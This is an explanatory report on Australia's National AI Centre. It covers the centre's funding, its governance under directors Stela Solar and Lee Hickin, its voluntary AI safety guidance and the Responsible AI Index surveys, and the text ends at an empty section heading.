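# The directors of Australia's National AI Centre: Stela Solar, Lee Hickin and the centre's advisory bodies

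## What the National AI Centre is and what its director can do

The National AI Centre (NAIC) is the Australian Government body that helps organisations understand and use artificial intelligence. It works mostly with businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones. It opened in December 2021 as part of Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Since 1 July 2024 it has been part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Two people have led it. Stela Solar, who came from a global AI sales and strategy job at Microsoft, was director from January 2022 to November 2024. Lee Hickin, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia, was appointed in March 2025, and his title is executive director.

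Much of the centre's work concerns responsible AI, which means designing and using AI with checks for safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. This was government policy before the centre existed. In 2019 the government released an AI Ethics Framework with eight principles, which six companies, including Telstra, Microsoft and two of the big banks, tested in a pilot. Such principles give a business little help with day-to-day decisions. CSIRO's *FAQ* on the new centre therefore described responsible AI, one of three opening themes, as a matter of practical tools and practices. The other two themes were AI at scale, meaning moving from a pilot project to full production, and diversity and inclusion.

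### The 2021 plan and its money

The centre began as an item in the May 2021 budget of Scott Morrison's Coalition government. A month later, *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), from the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, gave it the job of coordinating the country's AI expertise and addressing the barriers that small and medium-sized firms face in adopting AI. The centre would also support projects, bring researchers and industry together, and attract investment. The plan cited a 2018 publication by Seagate, the data-storage company, as evidence of need. It reported that 80% of industry leaders thought AI would transform their business and that 63% of businesses had difficulty knowing where to start. A vendor's figures are weak evidence of the need for a national institution, but the National AI Centre still describes its focus as getting organisations from curiosity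 about AI to experiments and then to uses that add value.

Press reports at the launch overstated the centre's budget. Sadler, in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre*, wrote that the Commonwealth had committed $53.8 million over four years to establish it (all sums in Australian dollars). In the Action Plan, the same $53.8 million covers both the centre and four AI and Digital Capability Centres, separate bodies that were to give small firms access to AI experts, tools and training. In *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*, Melissa Price, then minister for science and technology, put the cost of those four at $44 million, in grants of up to $11 million each. That leaves about $9.8 million for the National AI Centre itself, or roughly $2.5 million a year.

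That figure is an inference, and the other reported figure does not help to check it. The technology news site InnovationAus reported that CSIRO received $44.79 million over four years to run the centre as well as graduate and university programs. But Price's *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future* valued CSIRO's scholarship programs alone at $47.3 million, more than the total InnovationAus reported.

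The four Capability Centres never opened. Applications closed on 12 May 2022, according to Global Government Forum's *Australia ploughs AUS$44m into new AI centres*, and the Coalition lost the federal election nine days later. The National AI Centre's written duties included keeping the four centres' work aligned, so from the start it could not do part of its job.

CSIRO also sought private funding. InnovationAus reported that foundation partners paid $250,000 a year and in return helped create the centre's frameworks, tools and guidance for executives. Individuals could join the centre's network for free. Google was the first foundation partner, so a company that sells AI was paying to help prepare the centre's advice to businesses on responsible AI. There is no suggestion in the reporting that Google distorted the guidance, but it had an opportunity to influence the centre's work that a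 small software firm could not afford.

After Labor took government, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced a further $41.2 million for responsible AI in the 2023–24 budget. Part of this was to put the centre on "a more sustainable footing" so that it could support its Responsible AI Network, a group of expert organisations that shares good practice with business. Another $17 million was for AI Adopt, a new program of small-business centres, which left at most $24.2 million for the centre and the network.

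### Influence without authority

The National AI Centre is not a regulator, so its director cannot compel a company to do anything. The centre's current list of activities consists of guidance, tools, templates, practical examples and introductions to local AI suppliers. The 2021 list used the verbs "coordinate", "support", "foster" and "attract". Neither list includes the power to inspect a business, order a change to an AI system or impose a fine.

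Solar also had no laboratory. InnovationAus reported that the centre planned to build a network of Australian AI experts and leave others to develop and commercialise AI. Although Data61 had scientists, the centre had no researchers of its own, so Solar had to go outside her team for technical answers.

The director's remaining power is influence. The director can bring companies, universities and governments together, and the Responsible AI Network, launched in 2023, made this a standing arrangement. The centre also publishes voluntary guidance for businesses and sponsors research, most visibly the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant that compares what organisations believe about their AI practices with what they do. The findings don't bind anyone, but they can embarrass organisations and give the director evidence to cite.

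Only ministers and parliament can turn advice into obligations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) wrote in its budget statements that the government was developing a way to mandate guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The director could help with the content of such rules.

The AI Adopt centres are the part of this system that a small business is most likely to meet in person. Ed Husic, Labor's industry and science minister, announced four of them soon after the May 2024 budget, with $16.3 million between them, a little over a third of what the Coalition had promised for its Capability Centres. How, in *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*, listed the recipients:

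| Lead organisation | Grant | Main focus |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Australia, with the Advanced Robotics Manufacturing Hub | $5 million | Manufacturers |
| Redgrid | $4.2 million | Regional firms in farming, forestry, fisheries and renewable energy |
| Boab AI, with the Cremorne Digital Hub | Just under $4 million | Medical science, agriculture, renewables and enabling technologies |
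| elevenM | $3.1 million | A software tool that guides small firms through checks on their AI |

Eligible businesses get the training free. Husic issued the legal instrument that started the program, and outside organisations run the centres on government grants. The centres take part in the Responsible AI Network, and the National AI Centre lists supporting them as one of its tasks. The director's role is to connect the centres and refer businesses to them.

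### The move into the department

The budget of 14 May 2024 took the centre out of CSIRO, and CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* gives the transfer date as 1 July 2024. In its budget statements, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the move was "to better connect AI advice from across Australia with government". The department's *Budget 2024-25* summary added that the move would make the centre the government's flagship organisation for engaging with industry on AI. Neither document criticises CSIRO's handling of the centre. The case for the move was that the department was writing AI policy while the body that talked to business about AI was in another organisation.

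The $21.6 million that came with it covers four years from 2024–25, according to the Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 2*, the formal statement of each measure. It pays for a "reshaped" centre and a new AI advisory body, both housed in the department. The technology news site iTnews also gave the period as four years, in *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) and in its later report on Hickin's appointment. The department's summary says five years, probably because the larger package of $39.9 million runs for five years from 2023–24.

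The $21.6 million averages $5.4 million a year, and the budget paper does not divide it between the centre and the advisory body. The government later abandoned the advisory body, as Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported.

It is also doubtful how much of the money was new. Federal budget tables separate departmental funding, which pays for a department's own operations, from administered funding, which it handles on the government's behalf. Under this measure, the department's administered funding falls by $2.6 million in 2023–24, $6.4 million in each of the next two years and $6.2 million in 2026–27. These cuts total $21.6 million, the same amount promised for the centre and the advisory body. Across all agencies, the $39.9 million package adds only $15.7 million to spending.

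The government most likely paid for the reshaped centre by taking the same amount from elsewhere in the department. According to the budget paper, existing resources would meet part of the cost. The table does not name the program that lost the money, but it may have come from the centre's own earlier funding, in which case much of the $21.6 million was only moved between accounts.

Simon Bush, head of the Australian Information Industry Association, called even the headline figure "negligible" beside what other governments were spending, Information Age reported. His members stood to gain from a larger sum, but the smaller net figure strengthens his complaint.

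### A science agency's director and a department's official

The move changed who oversees the director. CSIRO has its own Act, a board and a chief executive. The board answers to the government for CSIRO's direction and performance, and the chief executive runs its operations. A minister can give the board formal directions but rarely does. CSIRO told a Senate inquiry that there had been only two since 2014, according to the inquiry's *Funding and governance* chapter, published by the Parliament of Australia. Ministers can also issue a milder Statement of Expectations that sets out priorities, and CSIRO replies with a statement of how it will meet them. Formally, a minister who wanted Solar to do something different at CSIRO had to go through the board and the management below it.

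Hickin has no board above him. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026), the transcript of a budget hearing on 2 June 2026, lists him with the department's officials under its science and technology program. The acting deputy secretary for science and technology heads that group, and the acting secretary heads the department. This is an attendance list, not an organisation chart, but the order of rank is clear enough, with the minister, Tim Ayres, at the top. Instructions can pass from the minister through the department to Hickin without a formal direction to an independent board.

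The documents show less of a contrast in how the directors were appointed. Price's launch release announced Solar's appointment and quoted CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, welcoming her home from the United States. iTnews reported in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO* that Husic praised Hickin's "deep understanding of AI" when he was appointed. Neither account identifies who made the decision, but both show that ministers treated the appointments as government news, including Solar's, which was inside a science agency.

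The rules on speaking differ more clearly, at least in parliament. At the start of the June 2026 hearing, the chair reminded senators that under a standing rule they may not ask an officer of a Commonwealth department for opinions on policy, and that the officer may refer a question to a superior or to the minister. Senators may still ask what a policy means, and when and how the government adopted it. The rule covers Hickin, who is a departmental officer. Its wording did not cover Solar while the centre was at CSIRO, which is a separate corporate entity, although senators may well extend the same courtesy to agency staff. The rule limits only what senators may ask and does not stop an official from giving a speech or an interview.

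CSIRO's independence has limits too, because it depends on the government for much of its income. At the same hearing, a senator asked Elanor Huntington, CSIRO's acting chief executive, whether CSIRO had requested its latest staff cuts or the minister's office had directed them. Huntington answered carefully, saying that the board was the accountable authority and that management worked with it to keep the organisation financially sustainable. When the senator asked whether CSIRO had sought more money to avoid the cuts, Huntington was again careful, saying that it worked within the funding it was given.

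CSIRO's independence is mainly about science. CSIRO told the Senate inquiry that choosing its research direction was a crucial element of that independence. Solar's centre did no research, and the government had set its tasks before she arrived. The board and the Act gave her some independence from the minister, but less protection than they gave a CSIRO scientist who reported an unwelcome finding.

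Solar stayed on as director for about four months after the centre's transfer to the department and so worked under both arrangements, while Hickin has worked only under the department.

| Date | Event | Where the centre was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | The Coalition government announces the centre in the federal budget | Not yet open |
| June 2021 | The AI Action Plan sets out its tasks and places it in Data61 | Not yet open |
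| December 2021 | Price launches the centre and announces Solar as director | CSIRO |
| Late January 2022 | Solar starts work | CSIRO |
| 14 May 2024 | The Labor government announces the move in the federal budget | CSIRO |
| 1 July 2024 | The centre moves | The department |
| November 2024 | Solar leaves | The department |
| March 2025 | Hickin's appointment | The department |

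## Stela Solar as founding director, 2022 to 2024

Solar came to the National AI Centre from sales rather than research. She had spent about ten years at Microsoft, where she was global director for AI solution sales and strategy, according to Trend (2021), who interviewed her for CSIRO when the appointment became public. Before that, she worked for a web-security start-up and for technology distributors. She had first planned to compose film music, and she often described her career in technology as an accident. She told Trend that she enjoyed explaining technical detail to people with no technical background, which suited the job. In CSIRO's announcement of the appointment, chief executive Larry Marshall said she had the "vision and industry knowledge" to help close the gap between industry and Australia's AI specialists (CSIRO, 2021).

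Her first large project was a Listening Tour, in which the centre held roundtables with 135 organisations from industry, universities, government and community groups between June and October 2022. The National AI Centre's *Listening tour* sorts what they said into six messages: support industry and small firms, broaden skills, speed up commercialisation, connect the people working on AI, build trust, and promote Australia's strengths. It reports that small firms went to whoever they already knew, which led some to follow a software vendor's path and others into research with a university. Women with AI skills who had taken time off to have children struggled to get back into the field. Participants had heard plenty about ethics and wanted concrete tools, and many did not know that Australia had its own AI Ethics Principles.

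AI hubs, universities and research institutes hosted much of the tour, so it probably drew people who were already interested in AI. The published summary does not count how many of them held each view. The tour was therefore not a survey of Australian business, but it set the centre's program. It led to a directory of Australian AI suppliers, a series of guides, the Responsible AI Network and the centre's volunteer Think Tanks.

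The request for tools led to a 2023 report, *Implementing Australia's AI ethics principles*, which the centre commissioned from Gradient Institute, a research organisation that specialises in responsible AI. According to iTnews' *Many Australian businesses stuck in building responsible AI programs*, the report recommended impact assessments, careful selection of data, fairness measures, pilot studies and staff training. Some of the advice was simple, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Fairness was harder because, according to Gradient's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, a system's owner has to work out what counts as fair in each use by consulting the people affected, along with lawyers and other experts.

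Solar also ran events. How's *Gig guide* describes the AI Sprint as a three-month competition that helped AI start-ups build prototypes ready to demonstrate. The centre's first AI Month, a national program of events, ran from 15 November to 15 December 2023, according to Hunter Business Review's *Australia's first ever AI Month launches*. Neither report gives results, so it is hard to judge what the events achieved.

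### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The best-known guidance from Solar's time is the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024. It has ten guardrails, which Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) names and describes. In brief:

1. Accountability and governance: make named leaders responsible for AI, and train staff.
2. Risk management: assess possible harms and reduce them.
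3. Data governance and protection: check the quality and origin of data, and secure it.
4. Testing and monitoring: test systems before release and keep watching them afterwards.
5. Human oversight: make sure a person can step in.
6. Transparency: tell people when AI is in use.
7. Contestability: let people challenge a decision that affects them.
8. Supply chain transparency: share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain.
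9. Compliance: keep records that show what the organisation did.
10. Stakeholder engagement: consult a wide range of people, including marginalised communities.

The centre's share of this work is uncertain. It was already inside the department when the standard appeared. In his release that day, *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, Husic credited the government and its work with business, and mentioned the centre only as the body that had commissioned the Responsible AI Index. Two months later, when Solar left, he thanked her and her team for work "to develop Australia's first set of AI safety standards". So the centre did contribute, according to the minister, but his thanks don't show who drafted the guardrails.

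### What she argued

Solar set out her views most fully in *Doing AI well* (Solar, 2024), a talk to the Royal Society of New South Wales. She complained that public debate treats AI either as extremely risky or as the answer to everything, when in her view the risk depends on the use. She said that some transport and infrastructure systems in Sydney had used machine learning and data science for 40 years, yet businesses told her that the polarised debate was making even basic prediction tools look dangerous.

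In her favourite examples, AI directs the attention of experts. At Royal Perth Hospital, four medical staff monitor 200 patients remotely and go to those who need help. Another system, for breast screening, handles the clearest mammograms and leaves the difficult ones to specialists.

The danger Solar stressed most was employees using generative AI without their employer's knowledge. She said that between 30% and 40% of employees were using it at work, and that 68% of them were telling no one. Managers then do not know which services their staff use or what company information they paste into them. Her first advice to any commercial organisation was to adopt a generative AI policy, whatever its leaders thought of the technology, because employees were already using it.

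The advice is sound even if her numbers are shaky. In a 2024 interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *Resilience in AI leadership*, she repeated the 68% but said about 85% of Australian knowledge workers were using generative AI. Both this and her earlier figure for employees could be right, because knowledge workers are a narrower group and use was growing fast. But the earlier figure implies that between a fifth and a little over a quarter of all staff are hiding their use, while the 85% implies that more than half of knowledge workers are. She named no source for either figure.

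Solar was cautious when discussing regulation. She told Trend in 2021 that the countries that benefit most from AI are those with guidelines and a coordinated vision for it, because these become "the highways for trusted innovation". She offered no evidence for this, and she was describing guidelines rather than laws. In *Stela Solar Leads A "World First in AI"*, a 2023 interview with Macdonald for the podcast ideaXme, she said the centre's role in standards was to collect and simplify what others had published, then commission guidance to fill the gaps. When asked about a global charter for AI, she said she did not have the answer. She also did not know how practical it would be to pause training of the most powerful systems, as an open letter had urged in March 2023, but she welcomed the attention the letter brought to responsible AI. She did not call for binding rules or oppose them in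 any of these conversations.

Macdonald also asked Solar about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and "the question of alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and the worry is that a capable system might pursue others. Solar replied that people used to ask her whether terminators would take over, and that chatbots had improved the conversation by letting people try the technology and see its real benefits and problems. That is a reasonable point about public understanding, but it does not address alignment. Macdonald's question was loosely worded and Solar's job was business adoption, so her answer is weak evidence of what she thought about the technical problem.

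### Two statistics about women

Solar told the Royal Society that AI can expose unfairness as well as spread it. One of her examples was a loan-approval system that the consulting firm EY provided to banks. Fairlearn, a toolkit she called an "AI model", showed that the system put women at a 7% disadvantage, and cut the gap to 0.3%. She added that the system had operated for a long time without AI, and that only AI had revealed the bias.

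The story goes back to a white paper by Microsoft and EY, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (2020). Dudík, Chen and colleagues used more than 300,000 loan applications, 8% of which had ended in default, to train a machine-learning model to predict who would default. Applicants above a set probability of default were automatically rejected. The model did not use sex as an input. They then compared its mistakes for men and women, counting both applicants it rejected who would have repaid and applicants it approved who would default. Fairlearn reduced the disparity from 8 percentage points to 1, with no statistically significant effect on the lender's costs.

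Fairlearn is a software toolkit that offers two ways to make a model fairer. One sets a different cut-off for each group, which US credit law does not permit for men and women. The other gives some past applications more weight and retrains the model, repeating this 10 to 20 times until the model meets the chosen fairness test.

Solar's numbers are closer to those in a later Microsoft blog post, *Model understanding with Azure Machine Learning*, in which Minsoo and Sameki (2021) wrote that EY had used real mortgage data and cut an "accuracy disparity" between men and women from 7% to less than 0.5%. Her 0.3% is compatible with that, although it does not appear in the post. An accuracy disparity is a difference in how often the model is right for each group, so the 7% does not show that women were missing out on loans. A model could be right about 90% of men and 83% of women and still approve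 both at the same rate.

It is unclear whether EY's model treated women worse than men. Dudík and colleagues reported in their summary that its errors affected men and women unequally, and they described this as a problem for men, which suggests but does not state that the model treated men worse. Trend Hunter's *Microsoft's Azure AI Platform Will Be Integrated with the Fairlearn Toolkit* reports the opposite, that the model was 15.3% more likely to give loans to men. Trend Hunter is a weak source, but Solar was not alone in presenting women as the disadvantaged group.

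The record supports her numbers better than her conclusion. In the white paper, the bias was in a machine-learning model that the researchers had trained themselves. *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models*, EY's own account by Shahsavarifar, likewise presents a case study on a loan dataset and does not mention an old system that had run without AI. The project is good evidence that engineers can find and reduce a bias in an AI model, but not that AI uncovered a bias that people had missed for years. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* explains that the dataset is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

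The journal's editor used ChatGPT 3.5 to clean up the transcript of the talk, instructing it to remove hesitations and fix spelling and punctuation. That editing could explain a stray word, but probably not the account as a whole.

The second example is Sapia.ai, an Australian company whose chatbot conducts early job interviews. Solar said that 37% more women applied when they learned that an AI would interview and assess them. She cited a headline in the *Australian Financial Review* of 17 May 2023 and a study done with a British university, but not the study's title, authors or sample. Without those details, the 37% remains unverified. The figure's meaning also depends on whether the researchers assigned applicants to the two groups at random, and whether they counted started or finished applications. Sapia.ai has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the chatbot. Even if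 the figure is right, it shows only that women expected fairer treatment from the chatbot, which was Solar's point, and not that they received it.

### The Responsible AI Index

The centre's own evidence on business practice comes mainly from the Responsible AI Index. Catriona Wallace conceived the index and developed it with Fifth Quadrant, and the first edition appeared in 2021, before Solar started. It covered more than 400 organisations and rated 8% of them "mature", according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*. iTnews reported that in the second edition, 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, but fewer than 24% had measures in place to ensure they were.

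Husic slightly misdescribed the survey figures he took from the 2024 edition when he said that 78% of Australian businesses thought their use of AI was safe and responsible, but that they were right in only 29% of cases.

For Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), 413 people with a say in their organisation's AI strategy filled in a 15-minute online questionnaire in March and April 2024. They said whether they agreed with eight statements about their AI systems, one for each of Australia's AI Ethics Principles. They also said which of 38 responsible AI practices their organisation had carried out, and the average was about 12. Fifth Quadrant then picked one practice to set against each statement:

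| Principle | Agree with the statement | Matching practice | Have done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 77% | Assessed the effects of AI on people, society and the environment | 26% |
| Human-centred values | 82% | Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22% |
| Fairness | 69% | Chose suitable fairness metrics | 35% |
| Privacy and security | 84% | Reported security vulnerabilities | 31% |
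| Reliability and safety | 82% | Carried out safety risk assessments | 37% |
| Transparency | 76% | Published the system's limits and proper uses | 29% |
| Contestability | 73% | Set up a way for the public to seek redress | 30% |
| Accountability | 79% | Gave named roles responsibility for AI | 27% |

The 78% is the average of the first column of figures, and the 29% appears to be the average of the second, not the share of the 413 companies that behave responsibly. The result also depends on the pairings, some of which are loose. For example, a company that complies with privacy law but has no security vulnerability to report would still add to the gap. The accountability pairing is much better, since it is hard to see how leaders can answer for an AI system if no one is assigned to look after it.

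Both columns rely on what respondents said about their own employers. Some may have overstated what they had done to look good, so the true practice figures may be even lower. Others may not know what colleagues in the legal or security team have done. Small business is the centre's main audience, but the sample excluded organisations with fewer than 20 employees, and 58% of it came from organisations with 250 or more.

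The Index score, out of 100, uses all 38 practices. Each earns two points if the organisation has done it and one if it plans to, and Fifth Quadrant weights five areas of practice equally. The average in 2024 was 44. This method gives generous credit for plans, since an organisation that had done none of the practices but planned to do them all would score 50, enough for "Implementing", the second-highest of the four levels. Fifth Quadrant changed the method in 2024 and warned that most results were not comparable with earlier ones, so the change from 82% and 24% to 78% and 29% is not evidence of progress.

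For 2025, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 decision makers and expanded the list to 45 practices to match the new standard. The average was 43, a one-point fall that means little because the list of practices changed. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) puts 12% of organisations at the top level, up from 8%, and 17% at the bottom, up from 16%.

The gap between confidence and practice persisted on a new measure. On human oversight, 58% of respondents rated their organisation at least 8 out of 10, but only 23% had put specific oversight and control measures in place. The gap was much smaller for record-keeping and for telling people about AI use. On Solar's own priority, 48% of organisations using generative AI had a policy or guidelines and had told their employees about them.

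Fifth Quadrant has since published results from an online version that any organisation can take. *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average score of 44 across nearly 250 organisations, which the firm took as a sign that the result fairly represents the country because the survey average was 43. But the online scores were more spread out, with 31% of organisations at the bottom level and 21% at the top, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. The online participants also chose to take part. They rated their own ability lower than the survey group did, at 5.9 out of 10, and only 20% had robust processes to detect unintended consequences and emerging risks in running systems.

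### Is voluntary guidance enough?

One objection to the centre's whole approach is that a company can ignore a voluntary standard without penalty, and the people harmed by a bad system, such as a borrower it wrongly rejects, have no say in whether the company adopts the standard. Australia has had ethics principles since 2019, and two-thirds of the organisations surveyed in 2024 knew of them, but most had not done most of the things the principles imply.

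Solar answered that businesses want to do AI well but find it hard to work out how. If so, clearer instructions should help. She also appealed to self-interest, telling iTnews that AI without proper checks can badly damage a company's reputation and the loyalty of its customers. Husic defended the standard on the grounds of speed, since businesses could use it immediately, whereas a law takes years.

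The disagreement is over why companies fall short. Guidance is the right remedy if they do not know what to do, but not if they know and have better uses for the money. The 2024 survey gives some support to the second explanation. For most of the accountability practices, more than half of respondents had neither acted nor planned to, and 69% had no plans to check an AI vendor's performance claims. Respondents had just read a description of each practice, so being unaware of the practices cannot fully explain their inaction, though they may still not have known how to carry them out.

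The 2025 survey does not show whether the standard works. About seven months after the standard came out, a third of organisations said they had it in place, and those at the top level were nearly three times as likely to use it as those at the bottom. The standard may be effective, or large organisations with compliance staff may both adopt standards and score well. Organisations with 1,000 or more employees averaged 47, and those with 20 to 99 averaged 40, which led Fifth Quadrant to call for versions of the standard better suited to smaller firms. The centre's October 2025 guidance reduced the ten guardrails to six practices.

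The government did not think voluntary guidance was enough for the most dangerous uses, and on the day it released the standard it also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. That position is better supported by this evidence. Guidance costs little and helps organisations that are willing to follow it, but nothing in four editions of the Index suggests that it changes what the others do.

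### Departure

Solar left on 15 November 2024. In her LinkedIn announcement, quoted by How, she wrote that she had given the job her all and that the centre's work had "reached millions of Australians and thousands of businesses". Husic said he had "very much valued" the work. In a longer tribute, printed in Consultancy.com.au's *Accenture boosts AI and security practices with new senior appointments* (2024), he called her an absolute powerhouse and said she had trained several thousand people in industry. These figures measure reach and do not show how many businesses changed what they did.

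By the end of the month she had joined the consulting firm Accenture in Sydney as managing partner for data and AI, How reported in a later *Gig Guide*. Her duties included leading its health and public service practice and its generative AI business. She moved a few months after the centre's transfer to the department, but neither she nor Husic gave a reason in these statements. In March 2026 she became chief executive of Stone & Chalk, an organisation that supports start-ups, according to Consultancy.com.au's *Stone & Chalk appoints ex-Accenture leader Stela Solar as new CEO* (2026).

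## Lee Hickin and the centre inside government, from 2025

The National AI Centre had no permanent director for four months after Solar left on 15 November 2024. Press reports of her departure and her successor's appointment do not name an acting director. Staff began revising the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in late 2024, before the next director arrived, and the revision became the centre's main publication under him.

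Ed Husic announced Lee Hickin's appointment on LinkedIn in mid-March 2025. According to Startup Daily's *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft to become National AI Centre* (2025), the minister cited Hickin's 30 years of commercial experience and his work with governments. Hickin had sat on a committee for AI Verify, Singapore's program for testing AI systems, and on a New South Wales committee that reviews AI projects. He had also contributed to the 2021 AI Action Plan and, while at Microsoft, helped the centre develop an AI safety standard.

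Profiles disagree about how long Hickin worked for Microsoft. The best figure is 18 years over two periods, from iTnews. This roughly fits the dates in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, which are 2005 to 2015 and again from 2018. Place (2026), who interviewed him for the not-for-profit site Community Directors, gave 35 years, but that can't be right because his official biography says he has spent a little over 30 years in the whole industry, including at IBM, RSA Security and Amazon Web Services. He was chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia from 2018 to 2023 and then led the company's AI policy work in Asia.

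### A second director from Microsoft

Startup Daily noted that Solar was also a former Microsoft executive, but raised no objection. The sharper published criticism concerns Hickin's work for Microsoft, which supplied technology to New South Wales agencies, during his four years on the state's AI Review Committee. Information Age reported that he had deployed Microsoft products that the committee had concerns about.

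One was Insights, an AI platform that New South Wales Police used to analyse evidence. The committee warned that it could bias investigations against communities that appear more often in its surveillance feeds. Legal academics worried about its biometric models, which are more likely to misidentify people from minorities. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had audited the platform, but Hickin refused to release the audits or a summary.

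The overlap was a real conflict of roles, but the committee still criticised the product. The refusal is harder to reconcile with his present job, in which he advises organisations to explain the limits of their AI systems to the people affected. He may have had no authority to publish a customer's audit, but a summary would not have been much to ask for.

Information Age nevertheless called him "a safe pick", because he had both urged companies to adopt AI and audited AI projects. That is a fair argument for this job, since a director who can only persuade needs to know why projects stall and what a busy manager will read. Neither his career nor Solar's is evidence that Microsoft has shaped the centre's advice. A critic would have to identify a specific piece of guidance and explain how Microsoft benefited from it.

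### From ten guardrails to six practices

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) appeared on 21 October 2025 as the first update of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It comes in two versions. *Foundations* is for small businesses, charities and others that are new to AI, and it offers 13 first steps and 17 later ones. *Implementation practices* gives detailed instructions to governance and technical staff. Both use the same six practices, which Hickin calls the AI6:

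| Practice | Guardrails on the same subject | First steps include |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Accountability and governance | Put a senior leader in charge of AI and write an AI policy |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Stakeholder engagement; contestability | Work out whom a system could harm and give them a way to challenge it |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Risk management | Screen each use for risks that are unacceptable or need extra attention |
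| 4. Share essential information | Transparency; supply chain transparency; record-keeping | Keep a register of AI systems and tell people when AI is in use |
| 5. Test and monitor | Testing and monitoring; data governance | Ask the supplier for proof of testing, then test before and after release |
| 6. Maintain human control | Human oversight | Make sure someone can pause, override or shut down the system |

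The amount of checking depends on the use. Drafting a marketing email with ChatGPT needs less checking than using it to assess job applications. A chatbot that answers simple questions in business hours, when staff can watch it, is low-risk, but the risk grows if it runs all night and takes harder questions. For riskier uses, the National AI Centre suggests that organisations consider paying an outsider to test the system. The centre also supplies templates for the AI policy, the register and the risk screening, which probably help a ten-person firm more than another statement of principle would.

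The changes came from consultation as well as Hickin's preference for simplicity. Technical specialists had found the 2024 standard useful, but most businesses wanted something shorter that they could act on. Some asked for advice on buying AI and on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. The centre had also promised to extend the standard, written for organisations that use AI, to those that develop it.

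The National AI Centre says the implementation version keeps every practice from the old standard, but this is hard to confirm from the table it published to match the old items with the new ones. The table matches the old items on human oversight to the new sections on accountability and testing, and none of them to "Maintain human control". Several other entries refer to sections that the guidance does not have, such as 2.4 and 4.6, probably because the numbering changed during drafting. A company that built its procedures on the 2024 version would have to do its own comparison.

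In its case for the update, the centre makes a smaller mistake by citing the Responsible AI Index's gap between belief (78%) and practice (29%) as a 2025 result. Those figures come from the 2024 edition.

The guidance is voluntary, but the implementation version lists laws that already apply to AI. A misleading chatbot may breach consumer law, a biased hiring tool may breach discrimination law, and company directors have a duty to manage the risks of AI. From 10 December 2026, privacy law also requires transparency about some automated decisions. The list is useful to business owners who assume that AI is unregulated because there is no AI act.

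### What the adoption surveys show

The centre also measures how many small and medium-sized businesses use AI, through a survey that Fifth Quadrant has run since May 2024, before Hickin became director. The centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* explains that the firm collects 400 responses a month from owners and decision-makers in businesses with up to 500 employees, and weights them by industry, location and size. Respondents report their own use, and different businesses may take part each month.

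The latest results published for the centre, in *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026), cover December 2025 to February 2026. In that quarter 43% of small and medium-sized businesses reported some use of AI, down from 45% in the previous quarter. The figure for February alone was 44%. Saadeldin described adoption as recovering after a slight dip in January, but the survey is too small to show this. With about 1,200 responses a quarter, chance could easily explain a difference of less than roughly four percentage points between quarters, or about seven between months, so these figures show no clear change in adoption.

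The estimated level of AI adoption is more trustworthy than the estimated change, because two surveys with different samples found almost the same level. *NAB report reveals AI adoption highest for SMEs in property and finance* (Tse, 2026) reports that National Australia Bank (NAB) surveyed about 670 small and medium-sized businesses outside farming in November and December 2025 and found that 42% used AI.

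Among businesses with no plans to adopt AI, about 65% either distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep control of their processes, and 54% said it was not relevant to them. 19% of businesses did not know how to use it. Adoption was below 30% in construction and agriculture, and above 50% in services and in health and education. Of the businesses already using AI, about half checked its output before it affected a customer. Fewer told customers about their use of AI or gave them a formal way to raise a concern. The centre's guidance lists both as first steps.

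### The website and the partnerships

On 7 May 2026, Hickin launched ai.gov.au, a website that brings together the centre's guidance, tools and examples. Organisations funded through the AI Adopt program supplied some of the content. Hickin's launch article, *A new front door for AI in Australia* (2026), repeated a phrase used about the original centre, which Sadler reported in 2021 the government wanted to be the industry's "front door".

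He told Place that people who were curious or fearful about AI had been getting their information from social media, companies' websites and intermediaries with something to sell. He didn't object to those sources but thought the mix was unbalanced. This is a good argument for a public website, and Hickin had himself spent 18 years at a vendor.

Two partnerships followed in August. In *Partnering to do Good Things with AI* (2026), Hickin announced the centre's support for AI for Good, a program run by the charity Good Things Australia, which teaches digital skills through local community groups. According to the charity, one in five Australians is digitally excluded and one in four struggles to use AI tools. Hickin wrote that people must not be left behind as technology changes, and that most want to know what AI means for them and where to start. Swinburne University of Technology will study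 how community groups can best teach AI literacy. That research may prove the most valuable part, since the centre has very little evidence about which kind of teaching helps, despite having plenty about who lacks confidence.

The centre will run training for small businesses with the other partner, NAB. Hickin's *Building AI capability through collaboration* (2026) opens by claiming that AI is already benefiting some of them. He cited the bank's finding that one in five small and medium-sized businesses using AI reported "transformational improvements", while their workforces' readiness scored 3.8 out of 10. The businesses assessed the improvements themselves, and the other four in five did not report any on that scale.

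### Risk, proportion and governance

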